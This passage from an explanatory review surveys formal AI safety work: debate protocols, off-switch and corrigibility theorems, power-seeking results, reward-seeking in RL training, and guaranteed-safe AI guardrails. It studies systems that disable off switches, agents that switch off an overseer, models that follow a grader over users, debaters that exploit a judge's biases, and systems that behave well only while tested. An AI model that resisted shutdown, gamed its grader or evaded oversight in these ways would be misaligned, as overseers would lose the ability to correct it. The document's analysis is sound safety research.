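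The success of debate also depends on how much stronger the debater is than the judge. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games and found that oversight succeeded less often in all of them as the stronger system's lead grew. When the lead was 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which normally means winning about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and much less often in the other three games.

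### Testing the training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Their main experiment used models with a billion parameters. A much stronger model judged the final claims, and Bob also learned from its verdicts on his estimates. Those verdicts would not be available for questions that nobody can check.

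Training still failed. Bob's accuracy stayed near 60%, Alice hardly changed from the starting model, and her average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In one debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50% even though he could see the text.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale. Their evidence is weak because they used small models and short debates, and did not test obfuscated arguments. The theorem requires an honest Alice who can produce a good argument, and these models apparently couldn't. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that rewarding honesty at equilibrium is not enough if training never reaches that equilibrium.

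### The judge and the random oracle

The judge in the debate theorems is much like the random oracle in cryptographic proofs. Both answer any question instantly and always give the same answer to the same question. Real people get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds. When developers replace the ideal judge with people, or with a model that imitates them, the step is similar to replacing a random oracle with SHA-256.

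A proof in the random oracle model relies on the oracle's answers being random, which no real hash function can satisfy, but the prover-estimator theorem doesn't require the judge's answers to be random or even sensible. A model that always gives the same output for the same input can therefore serve as the judge in the theorem. If the model tends to judge cheerful claims true, the theorem can still apply, but it guarantees the answers that M would give using that judge. This is a specification gap, because people wanted true answers.

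The comparison works better for a judge who can be persuaded of anything. The theorem assumes that the right answer to every question has a supporting argument that passes the judge's checks, and that no wrong answer has one. That assumption is false if debaters can find convincing arguments for both sides. Khovratovich and colleagues attacked Fiat–Shamir by using the hash function's code, which the random oracle model had left out. Debaters in training could similarly discover which false statements a particular judge accepts. Bob can't prevent this in the last round, where the judge's answer decides the reward.

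A judge is also much harder to test than a hash function. Anyone can attack a hash function, and a successful attack is usually easy to confirm. Researchers can test judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can check. Cryptographers have decades of experience with random-oracle proofs, most of it good, and debate has no comparable record.

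### Critics and replies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explained the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes and others questioned it. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always thought a protocol could be safe if it ignored every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty, in her view, was recognizing the honest arguments among them, and she said the new protocol didn't solve her original examples. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case, replied that the result should matter to anyone who had thought obfuscation threatened safety as well as usefulness.

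Barnes also doubted that honest debaters can always find a stable argument. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so it is about as unstable as an argument can be. And a model that has learned a language from text alone may know what a sentence means without having an argument a person could check. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove their claims in Lean and keeping debate for less exact questions. They don't know how many of the questions that matter have stable arguments.

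Irving agreed with much of this, and said that experiments since 2018 had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. None of the human studies comes close to that standard.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two debaters have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or the information she had. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails, so training a small Bob against a large Alice to save money is risky.

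A correct answer can also do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and tell the truth but still disclose information they should have kept private. The debate theorems don't cover this because their specification only concerns whether answers are correct.

Some researchers are looking for other protocols. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the two systems settle their disagreement with methods borrowed from mediation, which did significantly better than debate in the paper's experiments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single system, which proves to a verifier that it correctly carried out a long computation involving human judgements, much as a prover does in the interactive proofs used with Fiat–Shamir. This removes the need for a capable opponent, but the human judgements still have to be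 good.

Charlie Steiner raised that problem on the forum. If people consistently rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this. Bob then loses whether he disagrees with the judge or copies the judge's inconsistent answers. Irving accepted that systematic bias could make even M unsafe and called it "a big issue". The safety case tries to limit the danger by restricting the agent to AI research questions, in the expectation that people are less biased about them. But Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, gave safety research as an example of the problem, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

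## Theorems about shutdown and power-seeking

Debate is supposed to stop an AI system from misleading its supervisors. If debate fails, they may need to switch the system off, which a capable system might be able to prevent. One theorem gives conditions under which a system will always let people switch it off. Another shows that, in many environments, most goals give a system a reason to stay on. Both theorems are correct, but they assume a system that always chooses the best available action, and the systems developers train may behave quite differently.

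### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine with almost any fixed objective does better by staying on, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, suggested making the machine uncertain about its objective.

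In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but doesn't know U. It has three options:

- Act immediately, bypassing the off switch. This is worth U.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human knows U and allows the action only if U is at least 0. Writing E for the average over the robot's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the robot can do without waiting is max(E[U], 0). So it gains

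E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by leaving the decision to the human. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action in the bad cases. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone.

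The robot benefits only because the human's decision depends on U. It would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning, which could disable it whether its plan was good or bad. A year earlier, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to modify a machine's objective so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

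### Human mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p. At p = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting immediately, and for any larger p the robot does better by bypassing the human.

With these payoffs, a robot that favours the action will wait only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong. A robot that is 60% sure will accept a human error rate of up to 40%, but one that is 99% sure will accept only 1%. So a more confident robot defers less reliably, whether or not its confidence is justified.

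Sometimes the robot should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

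Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis of human error assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called such assumptions typically unrealistic and solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) modelled people with limited reasoning ability and found that the machine will still disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. That uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the machine will leave the switch working.

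*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make it better for an AI assistant to act without asking. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects her preferences. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Assistants mishear people, and people lie about what they want, even to themselves, so an assistant that understands people accurately will think ε is above zero. For any such ε, Rob will not ask if it is confident enough about the booking's value to Alice.

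One could reply that if Rob's beliefs are reasonable, it is right not to ask. Neth accepts this, but points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth's other objection is that a machine may not value new information. The off-switch theorem resembles I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may sensibly refuse information, because the information might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine can't be certain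 it will update exactly. Even a machine that values information may not defer. At ε = 2%, Rob would be willing to hear Alice's answer but would book the hotel whatever she said.

According to Neth, interesting guarantees can be proved only from strong assumptions, which many real machines may not satisfy. Weakening the assumptions covers more machines but leaves very little that can be proved. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer design obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility, so it is unclear whether the theorem describes language models.

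### A sign error

An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the mistake is in the machine's description of what people might want.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. Both values are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. A machine with this error calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, but both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

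In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and the human has the bad preference. These cases lower the human's expected payoff by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2, so the human expects to lose by using the machine. An off switch doesn't help because the faulty machine ignores it.

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI described a real error of this kind, in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward during training while they slept. People had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward taught the language model to write only that kind of text.

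If programmers make the machine shut down on command, whatever it has calculated, the human can ask for the safe action and switch the machine off if it does anything else. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid situations where the switch works, the faulty version will do so, and the human again expects to lose. Carey tried two repairs:

- Give the machine a large reward for shutting down. This makes machines without the error shut down too, so they do no useful work.
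- Pay the machine as much for shutting down as it would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the machine something. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit, for instance because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey concludes that the off switch should be a small, simple module, ideally with verified code, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The methods used to verify seL4 could probably verify this code, but they would not show that the machine has no reason to avoid the module.

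Six years later, Carey and Tom Everitt gave sufficient conditions for a machine like Hadfield-Menell's to handle shutdown correctly in *Human Control* (2023). One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the machine knows everything the human has observed.

### Rewarding deference directly

Soares and colleagues called a machine corrigible if it shuts down when asked, doesn't try to stop people from pressing its off switch or get them to press it, builds only machines that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman designed a safety layer with similar aims and proved that it works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break it.

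Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a more direct approach. The machine maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

1. It gets +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. It loses points for making the off switch less likely to work.
3. It gets +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses points for side effects that close off future options.
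5. It gets points for doing its task well.

The weights decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that earlier scores always outweigh later ones. Suppose the weights are 200, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task score runs from −10 to 10. Acting without approval lowers the total by 400 points, while the other four scores together can change it by at most 260. The best policy is therefore always to wait for approval, which is the theorem for a single decision.

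The machine waits because waiting earns points, so the result doesn't depend on what it believes about the human. This removes Neth's problem with misleading answers, but Nayebi's machine would also wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi acknowledges that a corrigible machine can do harm, and needs two more assumptions to prove that the machine benefits people on average. The first is that the human switches it off whenever the proposed action has a lower expected value than shutdown, given what the human knows. The second is that shutdown isn't harmful on average. The first assumption is hard to meet when people can't check the machine's work.

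A real machine would have to learn the five scores from data. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the errors in learning and planning, and describes what remains as an ordinary machine-learning problem. The abstract mentions mean squared error, which developers can estimate on test data. But the theorem requires the learned total to be accurate for every possible history, which is much harder to establish. A machine that maximizes the learned total will also tend to find the cases where that total is too high.

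The theorem for many decisions in a row is very weak because it covers only machines that value a point in the next round at less than a tenth of a point in the current one. Let γ be this relative value, and let S be the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2Sγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins can't exceed the fourth weight, and the other conditions make S more than 4.5 times that weight. So 9γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 0.1. Larger gaps between the weights don't help because they also increase S.

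With γ that small, the factor multiplying the errors grows at least tenfold each round and exceeds a billion after ten rounds. The guarantee of benefit is even weaker. Nayebi says it is informative when the expected task score never falls below the maximum possible score. This requires a perfect score in every round, and the formula then allows no error.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the machine's main goal and useful work its second choice. The machine runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a button that shuts the machine down. A machine that can't reach the button does its work instead, while a dangerously capable one escapes the inner sandbox and shuts itself down. For example, the developers could set up a website that triggers shutdown when the machine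 visits it, so that a machine that gained unrestricted web access could shut itself down immediately.

Conitzer proves informally that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI system in this way, on the assumption that for every dangerous level of capability there is a lower level where the following hold:

- Any system at or above the lower level can escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will finish testing some system between the two levels before they try anything stronger.
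- That system will immediately escape and press the button.
- The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof takes one sentence because nearly everything it needs is assumed. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and says the exercise is meant to show how hard it is to make the scheme foolproof. Each assumption rules out something that could go wrong. Developers may fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, or capabilities may jump too suddenly for developers to run a test in between. The machine may delay pressing the button. After a shutdown, a company may strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. Much of this depends on how companies behave, which no theorem about the machine could guarantee.

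### Why most goals favour staying on

According to the alarming theorem, a machine with shutdown as its goal would be an exception. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) studies environments made up of states and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

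Consider an environment with four states:

- **Start.** The machine can go to Off or to the workshop.
- **Off.** The machine stays there forever.
- **Workshop.** The machine can stay or move to the garden.
- **Garden.** The machine stays there forever.

The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states, one to each, in 24 ways. A machine that maximizes its long-run average reward will end up in whichever of Off, the workshop and the garden has the highest reward. That is Off in 8 of the assignments and the workshop or the garden in the other 16, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for twice as many of these reward functions as accepting it.

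The general proof uses the symmetry between states. Swapping the rewards of Off and the workshop turns any assignment that makes Off the best place to end up into one that makes the workshop best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the assignments that make Off best can never outnumber the others, whatever four numbers one starts with. The imbalance grows with the number of places to stay. With a thousand besides Off, and no ties, only one assignment in 1,001 makes Off best. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

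"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured roughly by the best reward the machine can get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent and uniformly random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for the Off state. It is 2/3 for the workshop, because the machine can choose the better of two places from there. Going to the workshop therefore counts as seeking power.

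"Most" here means more than half of the ways to rearrange the rewards, with each arrangement counted once. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown, and according to a footnote in the paper, people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Conitzer proposes deliberately choosing one of the 8 arrangements that favour Off. The result also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. A machine that considers only the next step compares Off with the workshop and ignores the garden, so Off and the workshop are each best in 12 of the 24 arrangements.

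### How people used the theorem

Turner and colleagues wrote that they made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and left learned policies to future work. But it is easy to leave out "optimal" when repeating the abstract's statement that "most reward functions make it optimal to seek power", and some people cited the results as mathematical evidence that trained AI systems would seek power.

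Turner later objected to this on the AI Alignment Forum. A conference talk had cited Turner's work as showing that most reward functions give AI systems an incentive to seek power, but the work had not shown this for any system that people train. Turner thought researchers kept discussing optimal policies because they knew how to formalize them, even though trained policies were the ones that mattered. Turner also admitted to fantasizing about retracting the paper.

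The mistake resembles treating a proof in the random oracle model as a guarantee about SHA-256, except that it makes people too worried instead of too confident. Trained systems could still seek power for reasons the theorem doesn't cover, so pointing out the mistake doesn't show that they are safe.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the argument applies to many ways of making decisions besides optimal policies, including some that make mistakes, as long as rearranging the goal redirects the choice in a similar way. Whether training a neural network meets this condition is an empirical question.

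In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorem to account for training. They assumed that a trained system has learned a goal that agrees with the rewards it received, and that all such goals are equally likely. Training does not constrain the rewards the goal assigns to states the system never reached, so in an unfamiliar situation those rewards could be in any order. If one of the new states is shutdown and several others are not, the counting argument applies again, and the system will probably avoid shutdown.

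This removes the assumption that the whole reward function is arbitrary, but still assumes that the system pursues its goal as an optimal agent would. Treating the remaining goals as equally likely is also doubtful. Neural networks extend patterns from their training, so a network rewarded for accepting shutdown in thousands of situations might well accept it in a new situation. Turner didn't think the result made progress on the incentives of trained policies.

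### What training makes more common

In very simple environments, trained agents can come close to optimal policies. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) trained small agents, called children, that earned their own rewards but sometimes received requests from an overseer, called the mother. A calculation showed that switching her off would earn the child more reward unless the reward for helping her was at least about 0.82 times the child's own reward. When their own reward was high enough, the agents in all five training runs of each "stop" version often switched her off, while those in the "correction" versions almost never did.

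Language models are too complicated for anyone to calculate an optimal policy, and training doesn't search all policies to find one. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in attempts that score well, even if it doesn't cause the high scores.

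Suppose a model thinks about how the grader will score it in 20% of its attempts. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 40% of the time. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success, the trait's share after one round is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%.

If the trait never occurs in any attempt, its share stays at zero however well it would have scored. The theorem about optimal policies does not account for this limit, so a policy of disabling the off switch counts as optimal even if the model would never try it during training.

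Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works on one task in a thousand is reinforced only when that task comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. *Physics of RL* found the same tendency in a toy model, where enough variety in the training tasks made reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start.

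*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for this in a real training run. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. In December, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reported no such effect from the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 went through a different training process, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect depends on how developers train the model.

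A model that seeks reward might resist shutdown to keep earning it, as the small agents did, but these experiments didn't test that. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that, for some learning algorithms, repeated interruptions need not distort what the agent eventually learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this guarantee is asymptotic and covers only those algorithms, so it doesn't show how an arbitrary deployed agent will behave.

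## Guaranteed Safe AI and the ARIA programme

The shutdown theorems depend on an AI system's preferences and how it makes decisions. A more ambitious proposal aims for guarantees that hold whatever the system's preferences, by using an external mechanism to block every action that lacks a proof of safety. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on this idea but has since dropped much of the original plan.

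### What no intelligence can do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their case in *Provably safe systems* on the observation that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. If a machine runs a program only after checking a proof that it meets a specification, an untrusted AI system can write both the program and the proof. Finding the proof may take superhuman intelligence, but a simple program can check it. One checker that can handle all of mainstream mathematics is 300 lines of Python. No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but the machine doesn't have to, because it can refuse any program without a valid proof.

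Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same rule to hardware. A terrorist group that wants to release an engineered virus needs software to design it, chips to run the software, a machine to synthesize the DNA, and perhaps drones to spread it. In their scheme, each of these would operate only with a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. They expect AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. People would generally deploy this code rather than neural networks, which look too messy to verify.

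They also call this the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling, because a hostile system will very likely find any weakness that a proof hasn't ruled out.

The first step of the argument is correct, and the attackers' failure to break out of seL4 on the helicopter shows that it can work in practice. But a proof rules out violations only within its model, and seL4's model left out the processor flaw behind Meltdown. Someone also has to define "safe" for a strand of DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone the hardest specifications, such as not driving humanity extinct, and suggest starting with easy ones, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials.

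### Three parts

A year later, both men joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a more detailed proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including every future effect that matters for safety.
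- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to allow.
- A verifier produces a proof, or other evidence that people can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to it. A deceptive system might also recognize the test and behave well until it is over. They cite bridges as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory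 later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Each component can be more or less rigorous.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a neural network that simulates the world | Probabilistic models that experts have checked | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | None, or whatever human raters approve of | Explicit rules for one setting | Everything people want, in every setting |
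| Verifier | A few tests | An estimate of the risk that converges as computation increases | A proof, or a proved upper limit on the risk |

A strong component can't make up for a weak one. For example, a flawless proof about an unreliable simulator shows only what would happen in the simulator. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, but notes that sound world models are still hard to build.

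### Balancing an electricity grid

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who directs the ARIA programme, lists energy grids among its applications. A simplified grid shows how the three components fit together.

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). Suppose an AI system controls a large bank of batteries that can add or absorb power.

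For the world model, let x be the frequency minus 50 hertz, u the power that the batteries add, in gigawatts, and w any other surplus or shortage, caused for instance by a change in the wind. Each gigawatt moves the frequency by a tenth of a hertz per second, so after one second

new x = x + 0.1(u + w).

The model doesn't predict w. It allows any value between −1 and 1.

The specification is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, so x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

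The verifier has to show that, for every permitted x, the controller chooses u so that x + 0.1u is between −0.4 and 0.4. At 49.5 hertz, for example, this requires the batteries to add at least 1 gigawatt. Since w can then move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz, the new x is still within the limits, and the same argument applies to every later second. If the controller is a neural network, the interval arithmetic used to certify image classifiers can check this condition. The check is far easier here because the network has one input instead of thousands.

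The proof is complete, but it may not be enough. If the controller could also disconnect customers, it could meet the specification by cutting power to a hospital, so the engineers would need to add more rules.

The limit on w may also be wrong. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost a gas power station, much of an offshore wind farm and many small generators, about 1.9 gigawatts in all. The grid operator held reserves for a loss of only 1 gigawatt. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and an automatic system disconnected about a million customers to stop it falling further.

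Allowing for 2 gigawatts in the model would double the power that the batteries must be able to supply at 49.5 hertz. Alternatively, the engineers could accept a small risk. If the probability that w exceeds 1 gigawatt is at most one in a billion each second, the probability that the frequency leaves its limits in a given year is at most about 3%. But the engineers would need evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure, and a record of past years may contain no event like the one in 2019.

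Ammann's designs therefore include a monitor that compares the real grid with the model, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. It is then enough to prove that, over the next few steps, the AI controller will keep the grid in a state from which the backup can recover. The system that disconnected a million customers was a crude backup of this kind.

### The most cautious plausible theory

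Nobody can write down the equations for most of what an AI agent might affect. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a guardrail that learns from data and maintains many possible theories of the world.

They compare the theories to a committee in which one member, nobody knows which, is right. If the committee blocks every action that any member considers too risky, it will never allow one that the right member would have blocked. But a large committee will always include someone who objects, so the guardrail has to ignore members whose theories fit the data badly. It works like this:

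1. Give every theory a starting probability, and update it by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it.
3. Find the highest risk of harm that any of the remaining theories assigns to the proposed action. Block the action if this is above a fixed threshold.

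Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α is 0.2. The guardrail keeps the second theory because 30% is more than 0.2 × 90%, and drops the third because 10% is less than 0.2 × 100%. If the risk is 0.1%, 2% and 50% under the three theories respectively, the guardrail uses 2%.

The theorem assumes that α is smaller than δ × p, where p is the starting probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true theory, so the real risk never exceeds the guardrail's figure, however long the guardrail runs.

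The proof relies on the fact that data rarely make the true theory look implausible. Suppose a coin is fair, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it lands heads 90% of the time. After one toss, the observer's probability that the coin is fair is 36% if it landed heads and 83% if it landed tails. Dividing 1 by the exact probabilities gives 2.8 and 1.2, which average 2, the same as 1/0.5 before the toss. Whatever the theories are, this average is never higher than the value before the observation. A quantity with this property that starts at 1/p reaches 1/(δp) with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δp. Since δp is more than α, step 2 then always keeps the true theory.

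This result doesn't require independent data, but the bound can be very weak. With a thousand equally likely theories and 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.00001, so the guardrail must take into account almost any theory with a probability above one in 100,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten slot machines, in which a payout that was too large caused an explosion and ended the game. There were 1,024 theories about which machines paid well. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' risk estimates. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the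 values in between.

The theorem also requires the committee to include the true theory. If every theory of the grid treats breakdowns at different power stations as unrelated, the best ones will still fit years of ordinary data very well, but none will account for a lightning strike that takes out several stations at once. The guardrail's figure would then be wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and hope to derive bounds from partial theories, such as an account of one possible failure.

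They also discuss a subtler difficulty, in which one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, and more data can't separate them. A sufficiently small α probably keeps both theories. If the true theory counts interfering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to interfere with them.

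### A predictor with no stake in the answer

A guardrail of this kind relies on a network to estimate probabilities, and that network might have goals. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is designing a predictor meant to have no goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this predictor with today's assistants, which acquire preferences about the effects of their outputs because developers train them to please users.

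The design has two main safeguards. First, the training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, the data record only that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. Second, training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make serious harm too likely even behind a guardrail. It would not be enough to show that dangerous predictors are rare among all possible ones. Accurate predictors are rare too, and training finds them. The theorem therefore compares predictors with similar training scores:

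probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any score before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so its usefulness depends almost entirely on how large they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't measure them. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause the kind of harm they consider. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal about consequences. That is plausible, but training can favour a trait without rewarding it directly, and they have to assume that this effect is small here.

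The theorem, too, assumes that at least one correct model of the world is among those the predictor considers. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that language and computer code can express every known scientific model. They measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so the theorem doesn't protect anyone from a hazard if the data contain no hint of it. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that it doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

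### Models of bodies and minds

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, thinks world models will be inadequate for the threats that matter most. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need data on the body's starting state. Google researchers spent years producing a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes.

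Dickson also points to how engineers use proofs today. A verification tool showed that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain bugs. It proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in a Mars mission. Structural engineers' models of bridges provide estimates with a safety margin. Anyone can check the steps of a proof, but checking that a particular drone or DNA synthesizer matches the proof's description requires physical inspection, and the machine may change afterwards.

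Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, replies that a model can be true without being exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the temperature or starting from a complete description of the building. The grid example relies on this, since w can be anything between −1 and 1. Engineers can also leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulator that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat many human players, though nobody proved how accurate the springs were. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

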